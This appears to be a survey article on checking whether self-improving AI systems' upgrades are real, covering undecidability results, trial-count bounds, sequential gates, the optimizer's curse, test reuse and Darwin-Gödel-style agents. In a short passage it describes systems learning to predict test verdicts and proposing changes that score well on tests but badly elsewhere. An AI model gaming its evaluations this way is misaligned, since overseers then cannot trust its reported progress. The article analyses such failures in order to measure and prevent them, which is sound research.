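The candidate is good if the gate rejects it and bad if the gate accepts it, so the gate is wrong either way. Using randomness doesn't solve this problem, even if the gate is allowed to err up to a third of the time on any given pair. Hiding the gate's code stops an outsider from writing this candidate, but the candidate still exists. The theorem doesn't cover gates that consult a person.

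The paper acknowledges that its result about gates is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem from 1953. Rice proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Once the incumbent is fixed, "scores higher than the incumbent" is such a property. The paper also proves, beyond what Rice's theorem covers, that no procedure can always find an improvement in a list that contains one, even if it can read the code that generates the list. The reason is that the list may include a candidate whose behavior depends on which candidate the procedure picks.

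A Gödel machine with true axioms accepts only real improvements, but it can't recognize all of them. A computer can list every upgrade that a given set of axioms proves to be an improvement, but it can't list all the real improvements and nothing else, because showing that the current program scores 0 may require showing that it would run forever. Any check that requires a proof therefore misses infinitely many improvements, though this result doesn't show how many of them would matter in practice.

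### Guarantees for a bounded score

The guarantees hold again if the gate limits what it measures. Suppose it considers *B* candidates, allows each program *T* steps, and limits the time for generating each candidate. It can then run every candidate and adopt the first one that scores higher than the incumbent within the time limit. This procedure always finishes, adopts only a candidate that raises the bounded score, and always finds an improvement in that score if the *B* candidates include one. The earlier trick no longer works because the candidate would have to run the whole procedure inside itself, which takes more than *T* steps, so it would run out of time and score 0.

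Testing takes at most about *(B + 1)T* steps, plus the time to generate candidates. Testing time grows in proportion to the number of candidates and the time each one needs, so a developer can plan for it.

But these guarantees apply only to the bounded score. The paper constructs a series of upgrades in which every step raises the measured score and lowers the true one. For example, a program might solve all ten of its tasks, but always just after the time limit. Each upgrade then makes it fast enough on one task and breaks it on another.

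| Upgrades adopted | Solved in time (measured score) | Solved too late | Failed | Solved at all (true score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The gate works as designed at every step, and nobody is trying to cheat. The damage is limited here because a task solved in time also counts toward the true score, so the true score can't fall below the measured one. The two scores become equal after five upgrades, so the next upgrade that passes the gate has to be a real improvement. Real tests often lack this protection, because they cover only some of the tasks that matter or a system can pass them without the ability they are supposed to measure.

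The paper's remedy is to repeat the evaluation occasionally with a longer time limit. If a longer evaluation takes as long as 100 ordinary checks and is run after every 100 upgrades, it doubles the average time spent checking each upgrade. If it reveals a loss, the developer may have to undo many upgrades. Nobody yet knows how quickly such losses can grow when the system proposing upgrades adapts to the schedule of longer evaluations.

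### What the theorem implies about speed

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), a paper about safety, argues from results of this kind that better hardware, faster algorithms and larger test suites won't remove the obstacle. That is correct if the goal is certainty about every possible program. But the speed of self-improvement depends on how often a gate misjudges the candidates a system actually proposes and how long each check takes, and the theorem doesn't quantify either. A gate that misjudged one candidate in a million would fail the theorem's standard but would barely slow self-improvement.

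The candidate in the proof is also very unusual, because it runs the gate and then behaves so that the verdict is wrong. Nothing required the edits in Karpathy's experiments to do this, and each training run had a time limit. Schmidhuber made a similar point about Rice's theorem, which concerns infinite sets of inputs, while a real machine encounters only a limited number of events in its lifetime. *The Self-Improvement Problem* says that its theorems don't rule out self-improvement, or useful gates for restricted settings.

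A more ordinary version of the problem could still make checking more work. A system that sees which of its proposals pass a test can learn to predict the results, and may then produce proposals that do well on the test but badly elsewhere. A time limit doesn't prevent this, because predicting a verdict can take far fewer steps than computing it. Developers would have to keep writing new tests or keep some of them secret. How much work this takes depends on how often systems learn to exploit their tests, which can't be predicted from the theorem.

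Demanding near-perfect reliability can also slow recursive self-improvement. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) gives the example of a safety gate that relies on imperfect classification and has a total error budget of one across a million steps. That gate passes at most about 87 of a million safe changes, while a gate that uses proofs passes about 500,000. A developer worried only about competence can usually tolerate more errors, because if a later test reveals a mistake, restoring the previous version undoes most of the harm.

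## How many trials it takes to confirm an upgrade

A test can show that one system is better than another even if nobody understands how either works, but only if it includes enough trials. The number needed depends mostly on the size of the gain and rises steeply as the gain shrinks.

### Why small gains need so many trials

In a paired trial, the candidate and the incumbent attempt the same randomly chosen task. Each gets a score between 0 and 1, and the tester subtracts the incumbent's score from the candidate's. The average difference over *n* trials estimates the true gain, μ. Quadrupling the number of trials only halves the error in this estimate, so detecting a gain half as large takes about four times as many trials.

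Wu and colleagues give a number of trials that is always enough for one simple test. The derivation has four steps:

1. Each difference lies between −1 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, the average of *n* independent differences exceeds μ by *t* or more with a probability of at most *e*^(−*nt*²/2). The same limit applies to falling short by *t*.
2. The gate adopts the candidate only if the measured gain is above √(2 ln(1/α)/*n*). A candidate with no real gain then passes with a probability of at most α, the false acceptance rate.
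3. A candidate with a true gain of μ has a measured gain of at least μ − √(2 ln(1/β)/*n*), except with a probability of at most β, the false rejection rate.
4. The good candidate passes if the value in step 3 is above the threshold in step 2. Solving for *n* gives

$$n>\frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha)}+\sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)}\right)^2.$$

With α at 0.05 and β at 0.2, the right-hand side is about 18/μ². Confirming a gain of five percentage points therefore takes about 7,200 paired trials, and confirming a gain of one point takes about 180,000. If the five points come as five separate one-point upgrades, confirming them all takes 125 times as many trials as confirming a single five-point upgrade.

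These numbers are an upper bound for one test, and Wu and colleagues warn against reading them as a lower bound for all tests. The formula allows for the worst case, in which the two versions get opposite results on every task, but most upgrades change the result on only a small share of tasks.

### Counting only the disagreements

A task gives no evidence about which version is better if both solve it or both fail it. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, work out the smallest gain that a pass/fail test can reliably detect. In their formula, the number of tasks needed is proportional to *d*/μ², where *d* is the share of tasks on which the two versions get different results and μ is the gain. The table applies this to a single test with the same error rates as before, using the usual normal approximation, which gives about 6.2*d*/μ² tasks.

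| True gain | Worst-case bound | Versions disagree on 20% of tasks | Versions disagree on 10% of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 7,200 | 500 | 250 |
| 1 point | 180,000 | 12,400 | 6,200 |
| 0.1 points | 18 million | 1.2 million | 620,000 |

The number of trials needed still grows a hundredfold when the gain shrinks tenfold, unless the disagreements shrink too. A small, clean fix might change the result on very few tasks, nearly always for the better. If the disagreement rate *d* falls in proportion to the gain μ, a gain a tenth as large needs only ten times as many trials. But randomness in a model's answers limits how far *d* can fall, because even two identical copies of a model that solves each task 80% of the time will disagree on 32% of tasks.

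Wu and colleagues tried such a test on an image classifier. They trained three variants of it, picked the best and compared it with its parent on 25,000 random draws from a fixed pool of images. The new version alone was right on 3,941 draws and the parent alone on 954, so the gate adopted the new version, with a measured gain of 11.9 points. They then trained three variants of the new version. The best seemed 0.4 points better on the images used for development, but on new draws it alone was right 401 times and its parent alone 405 times, so the gate rejected it.

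In a final check on 12,804 other images, the rejected version was 0.04 points ahead. If that gain was real, confirming it would have taken about 2.2 million draws at the same rate of disagreement.

Each check of 25,000 pairs took about half a minute, while training three variants took 70 minutes. Even 2.2 million comparisons would have taken less time than the training, although finding that many labeled images might have been difficult.

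Testing takes much longer when the upgrade is a better way of training models. Wu and colleagues point out that a good result from one trained model doesn't show that the method will work as well next time, so each trial has to be a new pair of training runs. In one of their earlier experiments, the average gain over 30 pairs of runs was 2.2 points, but the lower limit on the true gain was still far below zero, partly because the test allowed for far more variation between runs than is likely.

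### Stopping as soon as the result is clear

A gate can save trials by stopping early when a candidate is obviously better. Stopping an ordinary test whenever the result looks good inflates the error rate, so *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) uses a test designed for early stopping. The gate starts with a stake of 1 and bets half its current stake on the candidate for each task that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. The stake grows by half if the candidate was right and shrinks by half if it was wrong. The gate adopts the candidate if the stake reaches 20. If the candidate is no better, the bets are fair at best, so the stake has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20.

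Eight wins in a row are enough for adoption. But the stake tends to shrink if the candidate wins fewer than about 63% of the disagreements, so a slightly better candidate will probably fail however long the test runs. Smaller bets can detect smaller gains but take more trials.

ZayxShawn tested this gate on small language models solving grade-school math problems while another model proposed edits to their instructions. The gate had 40 problems for judging edits, and the researcher audited its decisions on 120 new ones. In some runs the starting instructions included a harmful line, and removing it was the one large improvement available. A greedy gate made about three changes per run, and 30% to 42% of those changes brought no improvement in the audit. PACE removed the harmful line, changed nothing else, and used about 18% fewer evaluations. When the harmful line was milder, removing it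 raised the score by about 18 points. PACE gained 14 of those points, and the greedy gate gained all 18.

In other runs, no large improvement was available. The greedy gate still adopted 13 to 21 changes per run, 72% to 100% of which were not improvements, and the smallest model lost about five points. PACE adopted less than one change per run. But ZayxShawn considers PACE the wrong tool when real gains are tiny and missing one does more harm than adopting a change that doesn't help.

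### A thousand upgrades in a row

PACE's 5% error limit applies to each candidate separately. If 100 useless candidates each have a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. To protect the whole run, a developer can set a total error budget, δ, and give the *k*th test a false acceptance rate of

$$\alpha_k=\frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}.$$

The fractions 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on add up to 1, so the chance of any false acceptance stays below δ however long the run lasts.

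With a δ of 0.05, the thousandth test is allowed a false acceptance rate, α, of about one in 20 million. The number of trials needed rises much more slowly than α falls, because it depends on α only through the logarithm of 1/α. For the same gain and a false rejection rate of 0.2, the thousandth test needs about 2.8 times as many trials as the first, and the millionth about four and a half times as many. A 40% fall in the size of the gain also multiplies the trials by 2.8, and a tenfold fall multiplies them by 100. So if testing seriously slows a long run of upgrades, the likely cause is shrinking gains rather than the number of tests.

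Reusing the same tasks in every round increases the number needed, but not enough to change this. Sun and colleagues divide their error budget among every sequence of decisions the gate could have made. With eight candidates per round, five earlier adoptions and a total error budget of 5%, their formula requires about seven times as many tasks in the 200th round as in the first.

A developer can also test several small upgrades together. By the worst-case bound, confirming five one-point upgrades separately takes 900,000 trials in total, while confirming them as a bundle takes 7,200 if their gains add up. But a harmful change can go unnoticed in a bundle, and none of the five upgrades can help produce the next one until the whole bundle passes.

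*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) describes a simulation of automatic approval for medical software, in which a developer kept retraining a diagnostic model as more patient data arrived. A gate with an error budget approved only two or three of the 39 updates, but the final model detected 95.2% of cases, compared with 95.8% when every update was approved. If the gate missed a small improvement, a later version usually included it along with others, and the combined gain was easier to detect. However, the gate delayed improvements, so the share of cases detected, averaged over the whole run, was 82.5% with the gate and 92.2% without it.

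Bundling stops helping when there is little left to gain. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang et al., 2026) analyzes a gate that adopts an update only if its gains on tasks the agent used to fail outweigh the largest permitted loss on tasks it used to pass. Suppose the gate permits an average change of five points on the passed tasks, and measurement error can add another three. Once the agent fails fewer than about 8% of its tasks, the gate can't confirm any further improvement, because even fixing every remaining failure wouldn't outweigh the possible loss. Measuring each candidate's actual losses, instead of assuming the largest permitted one, allows the gate to confirm improvements at higher scores. Even then, confirming smaller gains near a perfect score can take more and more evaluation.

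### When trials are limited

If a developer can't run more trials, an error budget makes the gate reject more good upgrades. Wu and colleagues simulated 40 rounds of self-improvement with at most 512 confirmation trials per candidate. A gate with a fixed 5% error rate passed a candidate with a true gain of 0.1, on a scale from −1 to 1, in 29% of tests. With the error budget, the tenth test passed the same candidate less than 5% of the time. No test with the same error rate and number of trials as the tenth could have passed it more than 15% of the time.

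When the largest available gains were 0.1, the simulated system with the error budget made only about a quarter as much progress as the one with the fixed rate. The budget reduced the share of runs with any false acceptance from about 4% to below 0.2%, but nearly all the false acceptances it prevented were of changes that made no difference, so they would have done almost no harm. When gains of 0.25 were available, the budget reduced progress by only about 4%.

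Allowing some false acceptances also did little harm in a second simulation, in which the system tuned a program for numerical integration. With a gate that relied on an eight-trial screen, the system adopted a harmful change at some point in 76.5% of runs. It still ended with a success rate of 75.8%, compared with 77.7% with a careful gate that used about nine times as many evaluations.

This helps explain why the greedy gate did so well in the comparison by Gao and colleagues. The table shows the average results for each of the five gates over the six combinations of model and task. TRUST is Gao and colleagues' own gate, and the last two gates are versions of Wu and colleagues' method.

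| Gate | Real improvements adopted | Adoptions that were no better | Final gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 51% | 45.6% | 23.6 |
| PACE | 8% | 1.1% | 22.4 |
| TRUST | 14% | 2.8% | 24.8 |
| Error budget, Hoeffding test | 0.6% | 0% | 2.8 |
| Error budget, Bernstein test | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Each gate could use at most 40 validation tasks per round. With so few, the Hoeffding version required a measured gain of about 32 points in the first round and 52 points by the thirtieth. Its poor result is therefore due more to the small number of trials than to error budgets in general.

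The greedy gate also benefited from starting with agents in which Gao and colleagues had planted weaknesses, such as an instruction to answer every question with the first title in the supplied text. Removing such an instruction gained so many points that adopting a few bad changes hardly mattered. Later, as large gains ran out, the greedy gate lost some of its early progress and TRUST overtook it.

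One of the greedy gate's mistakes was accepting a candidate in round 17 of a programming run. The candidate told the agent to stop once its program seemed to pass the first example in the problem. Scores rose on four of the 40 validation problems, fell on two and stayed the same on the rest, which lifted the average from 60.5% to 64.5%. Even if the change had made no difference, at least four of six changed scores would have risen by chance about a third of the time. On the 300 test problems, the average fell from 75.1% to 67.0%.

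Even 300 problems are too few to classify every adoption correctly. If two versions disagree on 20% of tasks, a test of that size can reliably detect only gains of about six points or more, so some of the adoptions labeled "no better" may have been small improvements. Measuring how often a gate errs also takes many adoptions. *BRIDGE* (2026) puts an upper limit on a gate's error rate by comparing the updates it accepted with a reference result. By the standard binomial calculation, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5% takes 59 accepted updates with no errors.

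The results support loose checking for systems like these, which still have large improvements to find. But the runs were short and changed only the harness, not the model's weights. Harness changes are quick to make and easy to undo. Training new weights usually takes much longer, so skipping a careful test saves a smaller share of the total time. In Wu and colleagues' image experiment, the test added less than 1% to the training time.

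Careful checking can also slow progress very little when there are enough evaluation examples. Sun and colleagues let a small language model adjust a program that classifies forest land over 200 rounds, with either 2,000 or 10,000 examples. Their gate made no false adoptions, while up to 20.7% of other gates' adoptions were false, and the final system scored within 0.04 points of the best alternatives.

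### Accepting updates that are "not much worse"

A gate can also make adoption easier by tolerating a small loss. TRUST, for example, tests whether it can rule out a loss of 10 points or more, which takes far fewer trials than proving a gain. Its formal guarantee is correspondingly weak. On average, up to 30% of adopted updates could lose at least 10 points, although the measured results were much better.

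Gao and colleagues varied the tolerated loss for one model on one task. With no tolerance, TRUST adopted no upgrades. With a tolerance of 10 points, the agents gained 11.6 points on average and their scores hardly ever fell. With a tolerance of 15 points, the average gain was the same, but 58% of the adopted upgrades were no improvement, and the agents' largest drop from an earlier peak averaged 5.3 points.

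Small losses can also add up when every decision follows the rules. In drug trials, researchers call this bio-creep. A new drug can be approved if it is not much worse than the last one, so a series of approvals can end with a drug that is much worse than the first. Feng and colleagues simulated the same process with a diagnostic model. An update could pass if it raised either the share of sick patients the model detected or the share of healthy patients it cleared, and lowered the other by no more than five points. Each proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, with the two measures switching roles each time. A gate that compared each update only with the latest approved version let about nine through. Both measures fell from about 79% to 72%, and the rule would have allowed them to keep falling.

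Gates that compared each update with every previously approved version avoided nearly all of this decline, approving only about one update per run and finishing at about 78%. The extra comparisons don't need a stricter error rate if the gate works from the oldest version to the newest and stops at the first failure, but the developer has to keep the old versions and run them on new data. Comparing updates only with the original isn't enough, because a system that has improved a lot can lose most of its gains and still pass. When the simulated proposals were all large improvements, approving all of them without a test gave the best results.

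An error budget that is never replenished also becomes a problem in a long run, because eventually too little remains to approve any upgrade with a test of practical size. Statisticians call this alpha-death. Feng and colleagues avoided it by limiting errors only within a moving window of 15 rounds, so that the budget used in earlier rounds became available again. This allows more upgrades through but no longer limits the total number of errors over the system's lifetime.

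These guarantees also assume that the tasks stay the same. A follow-up paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), notes that the earlier error control fails if the data change over time. A self-improving system can cause such changes itself, because people may give it different work once it has improved. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) adds a correction for the shift that each edit causes, but does not prove that the combined system is safe.

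Feng and colleagues concluded that their automatic gates could not control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggested a full expert review every couple of years, with an automatic gate approving updates in between.

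## Why the best-looking upgrade is usually worse than it looks

Self-improving systems often generate several candidate upgrades and adopt the one with the highest score. That score is usually due partly to luck, which doesn't carry over to later tasks, so even a test that is fair to every candidate overstates how good the winner is.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. When a decision-maker estimates the value of several options and chooses the one with the highest estimate, that estimate will be too high on average, even if each option's estimate is unbiased (right on average). In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, although the chosen option is worth zero.

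The overestimate grows with the number of candidates. If *N* candidates are equally good and each test has an error with standard deviation σ, the winner's score is too high by roughly σ√(2 ln *N*) on average. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) points out that this approximation is good only when *N* is large. The table compares it with the exact average for a σ of 1 point.

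| Equally good candidates | Winner's average error (points) | √(2 ln *N*) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 4.29 |

Even with only nine candidates, the best one can appear to be an improvement when none of them is. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) examined a run in which GEPA, a program that rewrites a model's instructions, tested nine candidates on 100 questions. When the researchers simulated the same choice with all real improvement removed, the best of nine still appeared to gain a median of 2.6 points, more than the 1.3 points reported for the real run.

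The curse is weaker when candidates differ a lot in quality, because a much better candidate will usually win regardless of luck. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some of their simulated numbers, but this pattern remained.

### How much of the winner's gain is real

Suppose a system generates 100 candidates. Their true gains average zero, with a standard deviation *s* of 0.5 points, and the test has an error *e* of 1 point.

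1. Measured gains vary because of both true quality and test error, so their standard deviation is √(0.5² + 1²), or about 1.12 points.
2. The highest of 100 draws averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The winner therefore appears to gain about 2.8 points.
3. True quality accounts for 0.25 of the total variance of 1.25, or 20%. On average, only 20% of the winner's apparent gain is real, which is about 0.56 points.

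Step 3 is an example of the Bayesian correction that Smith and Winkler recommend, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". If μ is the average true gain of all candidates, the corrected estimate is

$$\text{estimated true gain}=\mu+\frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}\,(\text{measured gain}-\mu).$$

Statisticians call this correction shrinkage because it pulls each measurement toward the average, and it pulls harder when the test is noisier. If μ and *s* are right and the gains follow a bell curve, the corrected estimate is right on average even for the winner, however many candidates it beat.

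A developer doesn't know μ and *s* in advance, but can estimate *s* by subtracting the variance due to test error from the variance of the measured gains. Hu and Tang tried this on small Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions. Each round produced four rewrites, which they also scored on 600 separate items. With a 16-item test, the top-scoring rewrite's measured advantage over the others was too high by 5.0 points on average. Shrinkage reduced the error to 0.6 points or less, although the estimate from any single run was imprecise.

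The winner's curse makes self-improvement look faster than it is. If a loop repeated the 100-candidate example ten times, with new test tasks each time, its measured gains would add up to 28 points, but its real gain would be about 5.6. Someone who forecast takeoff speed from the measured gains would overestimate the loop's pace fivefold.

It also affects how a developer should use extra computing power. With ten times as much computing power for testing, the developer in the example could either screen ten times as many candidates or test the same 100 more thoroughly.

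| Method | Winner's apparent gain | Winner's real gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100 candidates, original test | 2.80 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 candidates, original test | 3.62 | 0.72 |
| 100 candidates, ten times as many trials each | 1.48 | 1.06 |
| 100 candidates, perfect test | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Thorough testing nearly doubles the real gain, while screening more candidates adds about 30% and requires building 900 more of them. But screening more candidates produces the larger apparent gain, so a developer who trusted apparent gains would choose the worse method. If the tests were already accurate, screening more candidates would be the better choice.

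In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) found a real case in which testing was the weak point. They had an AI write sets of 100 skills (written instructions for an agent) and tested them on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Repeated runs showed that some skills helped. But comparing two skills on a single run each identified the better one only 49.7% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would, and AI judges did no better. A system that adopts skills this way can report rising scores without improving.

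### When the top scorer is the wrong choice

If every candidate gets an equally accurate test, shrinkage lowers the scores but doesn't change their order. The top scorer is still the best choice, but the developer gains less from it than its score suggested.

Testing some candidates more than others can lead to a worse choice. Suppose half of the 100 candidates get four times as many trials as the rest, which halves their test error to 0.5 points. Both halves are equally good on average, but the highest score comes from the less-tested half more than 90% of the time. The top scorer overall has an average true gain of about 0.55 points, compared with 0.80 for the top scorer in the more-tested half. Shrinkage helps because it discounts less reliable scores more. It reduces a measured gain of 2.5 points on the shorter test to 0.5, but a measured gain of 1.5 points on the longer test only to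 0.75.

The top scorer can also be worse than the incumbent, even when every candidate gets the same test. If the average candidate in the example loses a point instead of breaking even, the winner appears to gain 1.8 points but really loses 0.44. When test errors are independent, Hu and Tang's formula says to adopt the winner only if its measured gain is above

$$-\mu\,\frac{e^2}{s^2}.$$

In this case the threshold is 4 points, which almost no candidate will reach. Ten times as many trials would lower it to 0.4.

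Harmful candidates were common in Hu and Tang's experiments. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites did, depending on the model and task. On average, later rewrites lowered accuracy in every setting, by 0.2 to 13.5 points. Using somewhat stronger models made little difference, though all the models tested were small by 2026 standards.

### Reusing the same test

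These calculations assume new test tasks for every choice, but most self-improving systems use the same tasks in every round. A candidate that happens to suit those tasks keeps its advantage when the system reuses them. Later candidates build on it, and over many rounds the system adapts to the quirks of those tasks.

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues addressed this problem in *The reusable holdout*, a 2015 paper in *Science*. Their method limits how much each result reveals about the test data, partly by adding random noise, so that analysts can safely reuse it many times. TRUST, the gate designed by Gao and colleagues, requires stronger evidence from tasks it has used before.

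Hu and Tang measured the effect of reuse in an experiment whose design they fixed in advance. The loops reused the same selection tasks throughout and adopted any rewrite that scored higher on them. With 16 tasks, the final scores on those tasks were 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on new tasks. With 256 tasks, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

Reuse can also cause false rejections. If the incumbent won its place partly by luck, the next candidate has to beat an inflated score. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) describes an experiment in which one unusually lucky result set such a high standard that the system rejected the next eight candidates, although their scores were within the range of chance. To fix this, the researchers measured each new incumbent again before judging the next candidate. Three adopted versions scored 0.316, 0.327 and 0.323 when the system chose them,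 but 0.282, 0.288 and 0.305 when measured again.

An agent's results vary between runs, so repeating the same tasks removes some of the luck from its score. *DarwinX* (2026) reports that results vary even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from a model's choice of words. But only new tasks can show whether a candidate merely suits the old ones. *VERSE* (2026) keeps a separate set of tasks for the final choice, and the AI that writes the candidates sees only scores and brief summaries from that set.

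A final test on new tasks can be small compared with the search before it. Hu and Tang scored the first and latest instructions on 64 new items, 128 evaluations in total. This removed the bias on average, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points. In the 100-candidate example, one new test of the winner would add 1% to the testing, but its error of 1 point would be larger than the real gain of 0.56. Reliably confirming that gain would take about 20 such tests, or a fifth of the original screening. The larger problem may be the supply of tasks, because a task is no longer new once its result has influenced a decision. A loop that runs for a thousand rounds needs many new tasks, or its estimates will be somewhat biased.

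Correcting for the curse did not reliably speed up Hu and Tang's loops. They tried one gate based on the Bayesian formula and another that chose a candidate on half the tasks and confirmed it on the rest. Over whole runs, neither did better than adopting the top scorer. One possible reason is that the incumbent's own score was inflated, which already made the incumbent harder to replace. Larger test sets led to greater real gains on question classification but not on math problems. In these experiments, the curse exaggerated measured progress more than it slowed real progress.

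### Systems that rewrite their own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, avoids having to decide immediately whether each new version is better. It starts with one coding agent and builds an archive of modified versions. In each round:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive. It favors agents with high scores and few working offspring, but any agent that hasn't reached a perfect score can be chosen.
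2. A separate model reads the records of a task the parent failed and suggests one general improvement.
3. The parent edits its own code to make the change.
4. The new agent attempts ten coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more.
5. The system adds every agent that still works to the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

On SWE-bench, which tests whether agents can fix reported problems in real software projects, an agent had to score above 40% and rank among the top two before it attempted another 140 tasks. This focuses most of the testing on the most promising agents, but the other agents' scores in the archive are less reliable because they are based on fewer tasks.

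After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench had risen from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, its score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used in the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark, a gain nearly a third smaller. The optimizer's curse would cause such a drop, although a sample of 50 tasks could also differ this much from the full set by chance.

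A SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, and testing was probably most of that cost. About half of the 80 new agents passed the ten-task screen, and testing one agent on 60 tasks cost about $350, so the 60-task tests alone would have cost about $14,000. On Polyglot, with a cheaper model, testing an agent on 60 tasks cost about $5.

The archive was worth the expense, because the full system outscored two alternatives on SWE-bench. A version that kept only the latest working agent reached 23%, and one that always modified the top scorer reached 39.7%. In the full system, two ancestors of the best agent had scored lower than their own parents. A gate that required every change to raise the score would have discarded them. Their low scores may have been bad luck, or the changes may have helped only when combined with later ones.

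*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an agent's benchmark score predicts how good its descendants will be. The scores that the Darwin Gödel Machine uses had a correlation with descendants' quality of only 0.29 on SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot. The paper's own system instead pools the results of an agent and all its descendants, dividing the total number of tasks solved by the total attempted. This estimate had correlations of 0.78 and 0.63, even though the test excluded the branch containing the best descendant so that the estimate wouldn't include the result it was meant to predict.

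Wang and colleagues conclude that being good at coding tasks differs from being good at producing better agents. If so, even a perfectly accurate test of an agent's current ability could lead to the wrong choice of parent. But some of the difference is probably noise. Pooling gives each estimate more data, and the researchers judged descendants by the highest score among them, which is subject to the optimizer's curse too.

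At each step, their system also chooses whether to create a new agent or test an existing one on one more task, so it can stop testing a poor agent after a few failures. With the same limit of 800 tests, it used 517 hours of processor time on SWE-bench, compared with 1,231 for the Darwin Gödel Machine. The final scores were 56.7% and 53.3%, a difference of only two tasks out of 60.

Some agents get many more tests than others, so the system ranks the finalists by a percentile of each agent's likely success rate instead of by raw score. At the 1st percentile, for example, an agent that solved all five of its tasks rates about 46% and one that solved 45 of 60 rates about 60%, so the second agent ranks higher despite its lower raw score.

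In a longer run, with 8,000 tests drawn from all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the best agent improved from 53.2% to 61.4%. It also improved from 34.8% to 40.1% on tasks from a related benchmark that the search had never used, so a large part of the gain was real.

Such gains transferred less well in *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which ran Wang and colleagues' method with a newer model. The agent's score on a Polyglot subset rose from 50.8% to 77.9%, but its score on SWE-bench Pro, a harder test, fell from 16.7% to 13.3%. There were few independent runs, so the fall may be due to chance, but the large gain on Polyglot clearly didn't carry over to SWE-bench Pro.

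Liu and colleagues' own system reached 93.2% on Polyglot and 26.7% on SWE-bench Pro with the same number of tests. When it modifies an agent, it can compare that agent's attempts at several tasks, or compare the agent's attempt at one task with another agent's attempt at the same task. These records come from earlier tests, so the system can use them to propose better changes without running more tests.

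## How often claimed machine learning improvements hold up

When researchers retest published machine learning improvements under equal conditions, most of the gains shrink or disappear. Each improvement's inventors had already tested it and concluded that it worked, so the retests give a rough idea of how often ordinary research wrongly accepts an improvement. This can happen because the inventors compared their method with a badly tuned older one, got lucky in a noisy test, or found a gain that exists only in small models.

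### Undertuned baselines

Before training a model, a developer has to choose hyperparameters such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. A developer who spends weeks choosing good values for a new method, but copies the old method's values from an earlier paper, will probably measure a gain even if the new method is no better.

Several groups found this pattern between 2017 and 2020. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (2017), Melis, Dyer and Blunsom tuned several language model designs with the same kind of automatic search. The LSTM, a design from 1997, beat the newer ones. In *Are GANs Created Equal?* (2018), Lucic, Kurach and colleagues gave competing image generators equal tuning budgets, and most reached similar scores. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019), Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach examined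 18 recommendation algorithms. They could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort, and well-tuned simple methods often beat six of those. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) covered programs that learn how similar two images are, and found that several years of claimed advances had brought marginal gains at best.

Optimizers are the algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training. Most developers use AdamW, but many papers claim that a newer optimizer trains models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tuned AdamW and ten alternatives separately. For each one, they changed one hyperparameter at a time until no change helped, and repeated this for several model sizes and amounts of data. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW.

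Poorly tuned baselines explain much of the difference. Many earlier papers had used the same standard AdamW recipe as their baseline, and changing only its learning rate made training up to twice as fast, as large a gain as those claimed for most of the new optimizers. Soap, one of the new optimizers, was compared with a separately tuned baseline, and its claimed speedup of 1.4 times was among the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured.

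A fair comparison therefore takes many complete training runs. The ranking of two optimizers could reverse late in training, so stopping early sometimes meant picking the wrong one. Even careful studies can disagree. Semenov and colleagues ran a similar comparison in 2025 and ranked the leading optimizers differently, apparently in large part because they used fewer examples in each training step.

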